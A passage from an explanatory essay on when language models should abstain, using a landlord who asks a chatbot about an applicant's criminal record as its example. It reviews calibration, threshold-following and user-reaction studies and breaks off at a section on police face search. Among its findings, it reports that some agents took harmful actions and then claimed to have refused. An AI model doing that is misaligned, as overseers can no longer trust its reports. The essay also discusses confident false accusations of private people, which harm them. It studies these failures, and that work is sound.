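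In their comparison, each method had to sort answers into right and wrong. Where one kind of answer was much more common, they balanced the data so that guessing would sort roughly half correctly.

| Signal | Average confidence in wrong answers | Sorted correctly, all questions | Sorted correctly, birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement of whether it can answer | 49.0% | 62.9% | 58.0% |
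| Token probability | 76.5% | 77.1% | 68.7% |
| Agreement between samples | 31.7% | 76.7% | 67.2% |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 30.5% | 77.1% | 68.7% |
| Token probability plus popularity | 25.4% | 83.7% | 71.8% |
| Token probability plus the model's own popularity estimates | 31.4% | 79.0% | 70.0% |

Recalibrating the token probabilities made them much less overconfident but didn't improve the sorting of right answers from wrong ones. Popularity did improve it, because it added information. An answer that Wikipedia rarely mentions alongside the subject is more likely to be wrong. Every method did worst on birthplaces, the only questions about the details of a person's life, and even the best method sorted 28% of those answers wrongly. When Ni and colleagues trained the popularity method on one type of question and used it on another, most of its advantage disappeared.

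Newer models would probably do better on all of these measures, but the differences in which errors each signal can detect should last longer. Checking whether answers agree works well against random invention. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. In Monperrus's test, five models invented five different names for his research group. But three models produced the same false claim that he had received a prestigious European research grant, presumably because a researcher like him might have one.

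When a model wrongly gives an applicant a criminal record, the error is harder to detect if the record is real but belongs to someone else with the same name than if the model invented it. If the applicant shares a name with a notorious fraudster, the model can report the same conviction every time it is asked, with high token probabilities. Using popularity as a check could make matters worse, because a count of pages that mention both the name and the crime would also be high. The developer would have to count only pages about the applicant, which requires already knowing which pages those are.

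Token probabilities can also become less reliable after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after further training. Developers with access to a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, can train a separate program to predict errors from them. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these states contain useful information about accuracy. Ni and colleagues left this method out of the comparison because it requires such access and extra training. Internal states might reveal that a model is making something up, but they are less likely to reveal that it has attributed a well-remembered fact to the wrong person.

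### What web search changes

With web search, a model doesn't have to rely on facts it saw once in training. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) measured how much this could help, using 2,925 questions in which a model had to match an ambiguous description to one of two scientists. When models were given only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, error rates fell to between 0% and 3.4%, and there were no errors in six of the eight set-ups. Some models also improved considerably by reasoning for longer. The error rate of one version of Claude fell from 23.9% to 6.2% this way, without the profiles.

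The profiles in that test belonged to the right people. A chatbot that searches for an applicant's name has to decide whether a page is about the applicant, and a name is weak evidence. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested this with historical figures from the Mongol world. In five cases, two different people had identical names. Given only the names, five models got every case wrong. Given evidence about dates, family and political setting, they got 24 of the 25 decisions right and abstained on the other. Five cases is very few, but the result makes sense, because nothing in two identical names can show that they belong to different people.

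Search therefore replaces one source of error with another. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a man with the applicant's name committed fraud, and ten men in the city have that name. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that the applicant is the man in the report is 10%, however reliable the newspaper. A model that bases its confidence on the quality of the source might report 99%. If the landlord also supplies a date of birth and it matches the court record, the probability could well be above the 95% threshold. For accusations, a developer could require a match on something besides the name before the system answers.

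Some models already ask for such details. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied four models that used web sources to answer questions about markets in Ireland, Poland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states. In 66 of 105 Irish cases, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer until the user clarified the question, but it did so in none of the 195 Baltic cases. The other three models answered the Irish questions, sometimes with information about Ohio instead, presumably because it has a city called Dublin. All four had web access, so they differed in whether they detected the ambiguity and acted on it.

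### How far 0.95 can be from 95%

None of these studies measured how often answers about private people are right when a model reports 95% confidence, so any estimate must be extrapolated from other subjects. The last column of the table uses the landlord's figures, a gain of 1 point for a correct answer and a loss of 19 for a false accusation.

| Basis for the estimate | Actual accuracy | Average result per answer |
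|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 95% | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon on hard factual questions | 93% | −0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on the same questions | 76% | −3.8 |
| Mistral Large's gap between confidence and accuracy for rare toys (59 points) | 36% | −11.8 |
| A true record shared among ten people with the same name | 10% | −17 |

The second and third rows show accuracy across all the answers those models gave when told to answer only if confident. Their most confident answers were probably more accurate. The fourth row probably exaggerates the problem for a current model asked the right question. The result in the last row doesn't depend on the model's general ability, and a better model helps only if it looks for evidence of identity.

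When a model reports 95% confidence about a little-known applicant, its actual accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to well below 50%. Raising the threshold to 99% would not reliably fix this, because a model that confuses the applicant with someone else can report 99% confidence too. The developer has to measure accuracy on people with few web pages about them, and separately on people who share a name with someone convicted of a crime.

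Invented people could make the first of these tests easier to run. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave much the same way when asked about nonexistent concepts as about rare ones. If a tester makes up a name and checks that nobody has it, any criminal conviction the system reports for that name is false, so the tester doesn't need to search court records. A system that declined every question would also pass, so the developer would still need some real people to measure coverage. Testing for namesakes requires real records, or realistic invented ones that describe two people with the same name. Until a system passes both tests, the developer has no good reason to let it accuse a private person based only on its own confidence.

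## Experiments that tell or train a model what an error costs

Accurate confidence protects the applicant only if the system acts on it. The easiest way to make it do so is to write the threshold into the prompt and leave the model to apply it. Researchers have tried this on a few dozen models, most of them small or now old, and very few followed the threshold closely.

### Tests that state their own marking scheme

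Some exams, such as India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, deduct marks for wrong answers, with the penalty stated on the exam paper. Kalai and colleagues want AI tests to have an open rubric of this kind. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes the current version of Kalai and colleagues' rubric, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the earlier marking scheme, with its penalty of t ÷ (1 − t), so the best threshold for answering is the same.

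A model that always abstains scores exactly t, which makes a useful yardstick. For any other model:

score = t + coverage × (accuracy of the answers given − t)

Answering therefore beats constant silence only if the share of right answers among those given is above t.

Kalai and colleagues tried the rubric on four frontier models. All four abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below a model that never answers. At 0.9, this means that more than one in ten of each model's answers were wrong. If the penalty had represented the combined losses of landlords and applicants, they would together have been better off with a system that never answered.

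An experiment has to record the model's confidence as well as its decision, because the score alone doesn't show why the model failed. A model that is 95% confident in every answer and right 76% of the time would follow a threshold of 0.9 perfectly and still lose points. Another might have accurate confidence estimates but ignore the threshold.

### Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on questions that ranged from school arithmetic to very hard expert problems. The prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers, which ranged up to 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure.

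The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty for errors grew. On the hardest test, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%, although even a penalty of 10 justifies answering only at a confidence of about 91% or higher. Only 26% of its decisions were consistent with its reported confidence and the stated penalty. The models' confidence hardly changed as the penalty grew, so a rise in confidence can't explain why they kept answering. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

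The researchers then overrode the models' decisions by applying the correct threshold to their reported confidence. On a scale where always abstaining scores 0, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to just under zero. All ten models improved on the hardest test but stayed below zero, because applying the threshold doesn't correct the reported confidence, which was very high for many wrong answers. GPT-4.1-mini reported an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 points.

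### Stating the threshold itself

A model told only the penalty for an error has to work out how confident it should be before answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models that threshold directly. They tested GPT-4o and three open models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first made the models answer every question and estimated each model's confidence from token probabilities. Later they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

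This time abstention did rise with the threshold, and a model's earlier confidence on a question predicted well whether it would abstain. But GPT-4o strayed far from the rule in the prompt. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only 46%. It also shifted gradually from answering to abstaining, although the prompt called for a sharp cutoff.

Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to these decisions, and it gives a rough estimate of what would happen at the landlord's threshold of 95%. GPT-4o would abstain about 60% of the time even when it was completely certain, and it would still answer about 6% of the time when it was only 60% sure.

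Some of that caution may come from the prompt, which described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice. Abstaining looks more attractive when it brings help, and a landlord who is told "I don't know" gets none. The models also had to reply with a single digit, without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to current models that reason at length.

The prompt's wording also had a large effect. Under the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, the open model Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them led Gemma to abstain on over 80% of questions, and the researchers used the one that led it to abstain on all of them. A developer who tested only one wording could have concluded either that Gemma follows thresholds or that it doesn't.

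The researchers also altered Gemma's confidence directly. They measured how its internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered 500 other questions. This moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%, which is strong evidence that internal confidence helps cause abstention. But reducing the share of questions Gemma answered from 93% to 34% raised the accuracy of its answers only from 53.7% to 59.2%, so the signal it acted on barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

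### What following a threshold requires

Moon separates three things that a model needs in order to follow a stated threshold to good effect:

- Abstaining has to be an available reply.
- The model has to compare the threshold with the probability that its answer is correct.
- It has to have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

The main experiment covered 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages in the training of four model families. Half the questions came from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and half from PopQA. Moon gave the models the open rubric, either alone or with an added line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

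At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Anyone who saw only that figure might think the models had started to take the threshold seriously. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. Some larger models, which Moon tested separately, behaved in much the same way:

| Model | Abstention, rule only: t = 0.5 → 0.9 | Abstention, with "I abstain" line: t = 0.5 → 0.9 |
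|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small checkpoints | 24% → 19% | 93% → 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% → 68% | 97% → 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% → 3% | 82% → 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 19% | 63% → 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% → 14% | 38% → 41% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% → 66% | 79% → 80% |

Without the line, the small checkpoints abstained less when the rule became stricter. Some declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. In the worst checkpoint, this happened on 40% of the questions. A sentence that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced more abstention (55%) than the rule at 0.75.

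If a developer told such a model to require 95% confidence for an accusation and 75% for a clearance, it would treat the two instructions alike. With the "I abstain" line, it would decline nearly every question of either kind.

Moon tested whether the models could compare a probability with a threshold by showing each model one of its own answers, stating the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it. At a stated probability of 80%, a model should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and withhold it when the threshold is 0.9. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. They did better, at 0.18, on an abstract version with no question attached. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with its own answers, yet the table shows that the threshold had little effect on its abstention in practice, so a developer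 can't rely on a test of the comparison alone.

It is less clear whether the models use their own estimates of accuracy when they decline to answer. On average, the checkpoints declined more correct answers than they would have by declining equally often but only on the answers they rated least likely to be correct. This result varied widely between checkpoints and depended on which program graded the replies. Moon also tried two ways of adjusting for answers that changed from one prompt to the next. One nearly erased the result, and the other more than doubled it.

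Larger models can do better than these small ones. At a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 2 32B scored well above constant abstention, while all 12 small checkpoints scored below it. Kalai and colleagues' four frontier models at least moved in the right direction. Still, a new model may abstain more often when told to without applying a threshold of 0.95.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The obvious remedy is to have a separate program decide whether to answer by comparing the model's confidence score with the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers.

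Moon built a simple version of the outside threshold. The model answers every question, then judges in a fresh chat whether its answer is correct, and the program recalibrates that judgement using questions with known answers. When those questions came from the same mix as the test questions, the 12 checkpoints answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those answers were correct. At 0.75 they answered 17%, with 82% correct, and at 0.9 they answered 4%, with 89% correct. With the "I abstain" line, they answered between 7% and 9% at every threshold. The outside threshold scored clearly higher at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both methods scored about the same as never answering.

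The result also depended on the source of the calibration data. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and applied the threshold to PopQA, which deliberately includes little-known subjects, the system answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored below both constant abstention and the "I abstain" line. When the datasets were swapped, the system was too cautious. A developer who calibrates a system on questions about celebrities and then uses it to answer questions about applicants is probably repeating the first mismatch, which is the more dangerous one.

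Moon also varied the amount of calibration data for one of the models, OLMo 3 7B. At 0.75, the outside threshold did worse than constant abstention with 100 labelled questions, better with 200, and only slightly better still with the full 2,540. At 0.9, it did slightly worse than constant abstention even with the full set. The landlord's threshold of 0.95 is stricter than any that Moon tested in this way.

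### Training a separate judge

Terven and colleagues asked whether it is better to train a model to abstain or to train a separate checker for its answers. They used Qwen3-14B, whose calibrated confidence filter had scored worse on a second set of questions than declining every question would have.

To build the checker, which they call a selector, the researchers had the model answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times each and marked each of the 8,000 answers right or wrong. Then they trained a copy of the model, with a small set of added weights, to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was right. The rest of the system stayed the same.

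For the other approach they used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several replies to a question and training favours those that score best. They compared training with one threshold per question to training with three. In another version the prompts varied the threshold, but the reward always used the same penalty. The table gives averages over two thresholds not used in the reinforcement learning, 0.65 and 0.85. They did no training or calibration on NQ-Open, the second set of questions.

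| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: coverage | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79% | 43% | 57% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning, one threshold per question | 31% | 26% | 13% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, three thresholds per question | 28% | 22% | 10% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | 46% | 31% | 23% | 59% |
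| Calibrated confidence filter | 20% | 23% | 11% | 64% |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | 10% | 43% |

The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the filter and made fewer errors among its answers. At a threshold of 0.85, it answered 21% of the questions, and 11% of those answers were wrong, within the 15% the threshold allows. On NQ-Open at the same threshold, a third of its answers were wrong, and every method in the table did worse overall than never answering. The automatic grader made these error rates look higher than they were, because it rejected correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. A check of 150 responses found 40 correct ones that it had marked as wrong. The selector's advantage on TriviaQA remained after the corrections.

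The different kinds of reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results from one run to the next, partly because such training uses only the differences between the scores of replies to the same question. In this study, a correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention scored 0. If the model answers a question in all eight attempts, raising the threshold t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every score by 0.2 and leaves the differences unchanged. The model therefore gets no signal that errors are now penalized more heavily unless at least one of the eight replies is an abstention.

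When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, TriviaQA coverage fell by only 2 percentage points for the model trained on three thresholds, and by about the same amount for the version with a fixed penalty.

### Training on one penalty or on many

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B more directly, on examples of which questions to answer and which to decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and almost none at 0.75 or above. A threshold of 0.3, which was not used in training, should have made it answer more questions than at 0.5, but it answered only 17%.

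Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly fixed the ordering. In the single run that Moon tried, coverage fell from 64% at a threshold of 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But in both versions, coverage at 0.75 jumped to more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt. A landlord who asked for a quick answer could therefore remove the applicant's protection without meaning to. A threshold applied outside the model would remain in place, though a change of wording might alter the answers it is applied to.

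The same training on two thresholds worked better for Qwen2.5-7B. At 0.75, a threshold it had not seen, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, though this too was a single run. Moon also reports a 2025 experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models each trained for a single penalty beat an outside threshold when the penalty was high. But a single model that had to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt responded only weakly.

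That finding is relevant to accusations, where the penalty is high and needn't change from one user to the next. A developer could train one model for a penalty of 19, use it only for claims about criminal records, and still check its answers against an outside threshold. This takes more work than adding a sentence to a prompt, and none of these experiments tested such training together with an outside threshold.

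### Agents that act instead of answering

A landlord may also use an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, to screen applicants. The agent might send a rejection email by itself, before the landlord can question its answer.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents refuse or ask for clarification when they should. It used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask for clarification in the other. In one example, a file's own data gives its version as 2024 while an official register lists 2025. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

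The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have completed and 59% of those they should have declined. Newer models released since the study appeared in July 2026 may do better, but ability at the tasks was a poor guide to whether a model would decline when it should. Models that completed one half of a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the other half correctly.

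The agents' average pass rate was lowest, at 28%, on tasks with conflicting evidence. The screening agent would face this problem if a court record matched the applicant's name but not their date of birth. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only after the agents had started work, they had seen it in 74% of the cases where they failed to abstain.

The agents were also no more careful when an action would change something, whereas a person would normally pause longer before sending a rejection than before drafting a note about it. The agents refused or asked for clarification in 63% of tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of tasks that only required a report.

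Liu and colleagues count an agent as abstaining only if it says so. That definition suits the user, but an agent that stops without saying so is just as safe for the applicant. When the right course was to abstain, the agents did so openly in 60% of runs, stopped without saying so in another 18%, and went ahead in 20%. In the remaining 3% they acted and then claimed to have refused, so a developer who monitored only the final messages would record those harmful actions as abstentions. Checking the log of actions would catch most of these cases.

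### Telling the model who bears the loss

The prompts with penalties and thresholds specify how bad an error is but not who it harms, and none of these experiments varied who was harmed. This omission is a problem if the developer relies on an instruction such as "be careful about harm to other people" and leaves the weighing to the model. It isn't a problem with a threshold applied outside the model, because the developer includes the applicant's loss in the formula and the program only compares two numbers.

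An experiment that varied who bears the loss would be fairly easy to run. The prompt could describe the same loss of 19 points as falling entirely on the user, as falling mostly on a named third party, or as only a deduction from a score. The researchers would also have to vary the size of the loss, because a model whose answers don't depend on penalties would respond the same way to all three versions and so seem impartial.

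## Studies of people: what abstention costs users and how they weigh harm to others

The earlier calculations set r, the landlord's loss from an abstention, at 0 or 1 mainly for simplicity. With the landlord's figures, each one-point increase in r lowers the all-parties threshold by 0.05, so it matters whether r is closer to 0 or 5. Studies of how people react to refusals help narrow that range. Other experiments measure how much money people will give up to spare a stranger pain, which has some bearing on w.

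### How many withheld answers would have been right

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions designed to catch common misconceptions. For each question, a model listed the facts it needed, rated its confidence in each one, and answered only if the average was at least 0.90. For comparison, the same models had to answer every question after ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

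On average, each model withheld about 100 answers. When the models had to answer, they got 31.3% of these questions wrong, compared with 13.1% of all questions. They were therefore better than chance at choosing when to abstain, but the other 68.7% of abstentions withheld a correct answer, which Şenol calls "lost value". Two variants of the method did slightly better, with 36.0% and 34.4% of abstentions coinciding with an error.

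Whether that is a bad trade depends on whose losses count. Suppose 100 withheld answers had been accusations against applicants, 69 of them right and 31 wrong. By the landlord's figures, landlords would have gained 69 points and lost 31, so abstaining leaves them 38 points worse off. It also spares the applicants a loss of 558 points (31 wrong accusations at 18 points each). The system could therefore be too cautious for landlords' purposes even if its threshold for answering is too low once applicants' losses are counted.

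We should expect a strict threshold to lose a lot of value. If a calibrated system answers only when it is at least 95% confident, nine in ten of the answers it withholds at 90% confidence are right.

Lost value isn't an estimate of r, though, because the formula already counts the missed gain from a correct answer as b. The loss r covers only what leaves the landlord worse off than before they asked, such as wasted time and irritation.

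### How users react to a refusal

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 general-knowledge questions each, with replies. Some replies were true and some were false, and most participants also saw some refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. False answers scored about 0.75 points lower than true ones. Refusals scored lowest, about 1.9 points below the average for true and false answers combined. Participants also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they preferred even an answer they had some doubts about to no answer.

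These satisfaction ratings are a poor measure of loss, because participants had no stake in the answers and were not told which were false. A landlord who turns away a good tenant because of a false report loses money even if the reply seemed excellent. Taken literally, the ratings would put r at about 5 on the landlord's scale, where a right answer and a wrong one differ by 2 points. The user-only threshold would then be zero, and the all-parties threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.70. The ratings do support the earlier concern that training on user approval favours answering.

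Although participants disliked individual refusals, they gave similar overall ratings to systems that never refused, refused twice or refused four times. When there were two refusals, explaining them, for instance by saying the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. This is a practical reason to reserve the strict threshold for accusations, so that refusals stay rare enough for an explanation to help.

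Refusals also didn't make participants trust the system's other answers more. This slightly eases the worry that landlords would stop checking court records once they saw the system refuse some questions, although nobody told these participants that the system had a threshold.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied behaviour instead of ratings, using logs of real conversations with 15 models. The same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, largely by chance, so Kireyev compared how often users wrote again after a refusal and after an answer. Of 13 combinations of model and log with precise enough data, seven showed a drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal, and six showed no clear effect. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, and comparing similar requests adjusts for this. For one model, Koala-13b, the adjustment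 reduced the gap from 21 points to 3.

These figures probably reflect the developer's loss more than the user's. A landlord who closes the chat may have gone to check the court register, which is what they should do. The requests were also risky ones, which models mostly refuse because of policy rather than lack of knowledge. The same limit applies to *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), which used nearly 50,000 comparisons in which people chose between two models' replies. According to Kireyev, that study found that refusals on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%.

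An r between 0 and 0.5 seems reasonable for a landlord who can search public records, since a refusal wastes a minute and causes some annoyance but leaves every other source available. This puts the threshold between 0.925 and 0.95. It would be lower for a user with no other source.

Users' responses to a refusal may matter more to the applicant than r does. In Kireyev's log for GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pushed harder. If a chatbot declines to accuse an applicant 80% of the time and decides independently at each attempt, a landlord who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting the accusation. The developer can prevent this by storing the decision and changing it only when the landlord supplies new evidence, such as a date of birth. The developer can't stop the landlord from trying another chatbot that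 declines less often, which is one argument for a minimum threshold that applies to every provider.

### Hedged accusations

A hedged accusation is still an answer, but the landlord may be less inclined to believe it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how much hedges reduce people's acceptance of an AI partner's statements. In one version, the researchers hedged exactly the statements that were wrong. In another, the system hedged when its own measure of uncertainty was high, and 69% of the statements it hedged were wrong.

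| Statement | Accepted in the version without hedges | Accepted in the version with hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' hedges: wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| Researchers' hedges: correct, not hedged | 79% | 74% |
| System's hedges: wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| System's hedges: wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| System's hedges: correct, hedged | 87% | 49% |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. In that row, people still accepted a third of the false statements, even though the hedges were in exactly the right places. If the applicant's loss fell in the same proportion, from 18 to about 10, the threshold for accusing would drop only from 0.95 to 0.92.

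That probably overstates the benefit of hedging. A landlord with several applicants doesn't have to believe an accusation to act on it, because suspicion is enough reason to pick someone else. A hedge makes the landlord more careful, which may mean rejecting the applicant. Hedges can also hurt applicants with clean records. If the last row is any guide, saying "I think she has no convictions, but I'm not certain" could remove much of the benefit of correctly telling the landlord that her record is clean.

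The form of a warning also affects how much people rely on an answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. In their own experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI system that was wrong on half of them. Participants saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or the uncertain words shaded in red. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, and the scores for each step made them check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. If the landlord decides not to check the court register because of a percentage on the screen, the applicant loses a protection against the AI's errors.

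A developer also cannot assume that a model will hedge in the right places by itself. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that models hedge too little. In one study it covers, models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe, and an accusation of a crime is severe. A disclaimer gives the applicant little protection, even if it helps the provider in court.

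### Partial answers, pointers and clarifying questions

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate replies to requests that a model might refuse on safety grounds, including privacy. Of the refusals, people most liked partial answers, which gave general information without specifics and didn't mention declining. These drew less than half as much negative reaction as flat refusals. Explained refusals and offers of related information came in between.

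In the landlord's case, a partial answer might describe how landlords usually treat old convictions without mentioning the applicant's record. Nothing in it is false, but users like it partly because it hides the refusal, and hiding the refusal puts the applicant at risk. A landlord who asks about a named person and gets three paragraphs about convictions may conclude that the person has one. The reply should state plainly that it contains no information about the applicant, even if users like it less.

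Referring the landlord to the official record can help both people, because the landlord gets a better source than the chatbot and the applicant is judged on a real record instead of a guess. The system should give the same referral whenever someone asks about a private person's convictions. If it did so only when it suspected a conviction, the referral would imply that the person had one. The system should also remind the landlord to check that the date of birth matches, since a court search can turn up someone else with the same name as easily as a chatbot can.

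Asking the same chatbot more questions is a poor substitute for that search. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help and could then ask it follow-up questions. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, with no meaningful gain in accuracy, but became more confident in 19 of them.

If the system might confuse the applicant with someone else, it can ask which person the landlord means. The landlord only has to send one more message, and the applicant's date of birth is probably on the application form. The question protects the applicant only if the system then compares the reply with the record. If the system instead takes the reply as confirmation that it has the right person, it would make the same false accusation with more confidence. Neither Nahar and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested clarifying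 questions, so it is unclear how much such questions would annoy users.

### Paying to spare a stranger

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known measurement of how people weigh harm to others. The researchers put 160 people into anonymous pairs and made one member of each pair the decider. The decider repeatedly chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks were for the decider in half the choices and for the other person in the rest, but the decider always kept the money. The shocks were mildly painful, the choices were secret, and the researchers carried out one choice at the end.

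According to Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, deciders gave up an average of 20p to prevent a shock to themselves and 40p to prevent one to the stranger. They wanted 30p to add a shock for themselves and 50p to add one for the stranger. If w is the price for the stranger's shock divided by the price for the decider's own, it is 2 for preventing shocks and about 1.7 for adding them. Either value would raise the landlord's threshold from 0.95 to about 0.97.

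People seem to treat a stranger's money differently from a stranger's pain. At the end of the same experiment, participants gave only 20% of their winnings to charity. *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* found that people were more willing to risk a financial loss for someone else than for themselves, which suggests a w below 1. If w were 0.5, the threshold would be 0.91. Experiments on money or pain don't fit the case of a falsely accused applicant well, because the applicant may lose a deposit, a home and a reputation.

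Whether the decider stands to gain or lose money also changes the result. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, repeated the shock experiment with 80 people and again found that deciders showed more concern for the stranger than for themselves when they stood to gain money. When more shocks meant losing less money, this difference disappeared, which corresponds to a w of about 1. A landlord who screens applicants is mostly trying to avoid a loss, so the loss version is probably the closer match.

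*Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn and colleagues, 2017) also replicated the original effect, but found that people were very reluctant to accept harm themselves to benefit someone else. In the landlord's case, this distinguishes accusing an applicant from clearing one. People may be willing to give up an answer to avoid hurting an applicant, yet unwilling to risk a bad tenant so that an applicant can have a flat. Using a single w for the applicant's losses and gains would hide that difference.

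A chatbot's answer only risks harm, whereas a shock in the original experiment was certain once the researchers carried out the choice. *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others* found that people chose the safe option more often when a stranger would feel the pain, but took a stranger's pain less seriously when it was merely possible. Risk could therefore raise or lower w.

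In the threshold formula, w is the weight that the applicant's loss ought to have, which experiments on how people behave cannot settle. The experiments are evidence against the idea that ordinary people give a stranger's suffering no weight, which the user-only threshold of 0.50 assumes. As w increases from 0.5 to 2, the threshold rises only from 0.91 to 0.97.

But the deciders had felt the shocks themselves and knew that their choices could hurt a real, though anonymous, person. A landlord reading a fluent answer may not suspect that it is false, and the developer sees only an error rate. In a second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a dose of the hormone oxytocin restored the extra concern for strangers when money was at risk, and participants who took it were more likely to see the task as harming someone. If concern depends on seeing the harm, landlords' impatience with a cautious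 chatbot is little evidence of how much they would care about the applicant if they knew the harm a wrong answer could cause.

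## Two systems changed in use: police face searches and software bug reports

The landlord's threshold is hypothetical, but two organisations have had to decide how many doubtful answers to let through when mistakes could harm other people. In 2024 British police chiefs made a face-search system return no match more often, then reversed the change the following month because their forces wanted more leads. In early 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after false, AI-written reports took up much of their time.

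### When a face search returns nobody

Police officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores each photograph for its similarity to the suspect's face and returns those above a threshold, closest first. If no photograph scores high enough, the search returns no photographs, which counts as an abstention. Police forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

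In a police face search, the officer is the user, and the third party is anyone whose photograph the system returns by mistake. That person may never have been convicted of anything, because police have kept the photographs of many people they released without charge, as Wilding (2026) describes in *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

A similarity score differs from confidence as defined so far, because a score of 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person. To find out how often matches with a given score are correct, someone has to run searches with known answers, and the result holds only for the software tested.

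### The threshold goes up and comes down

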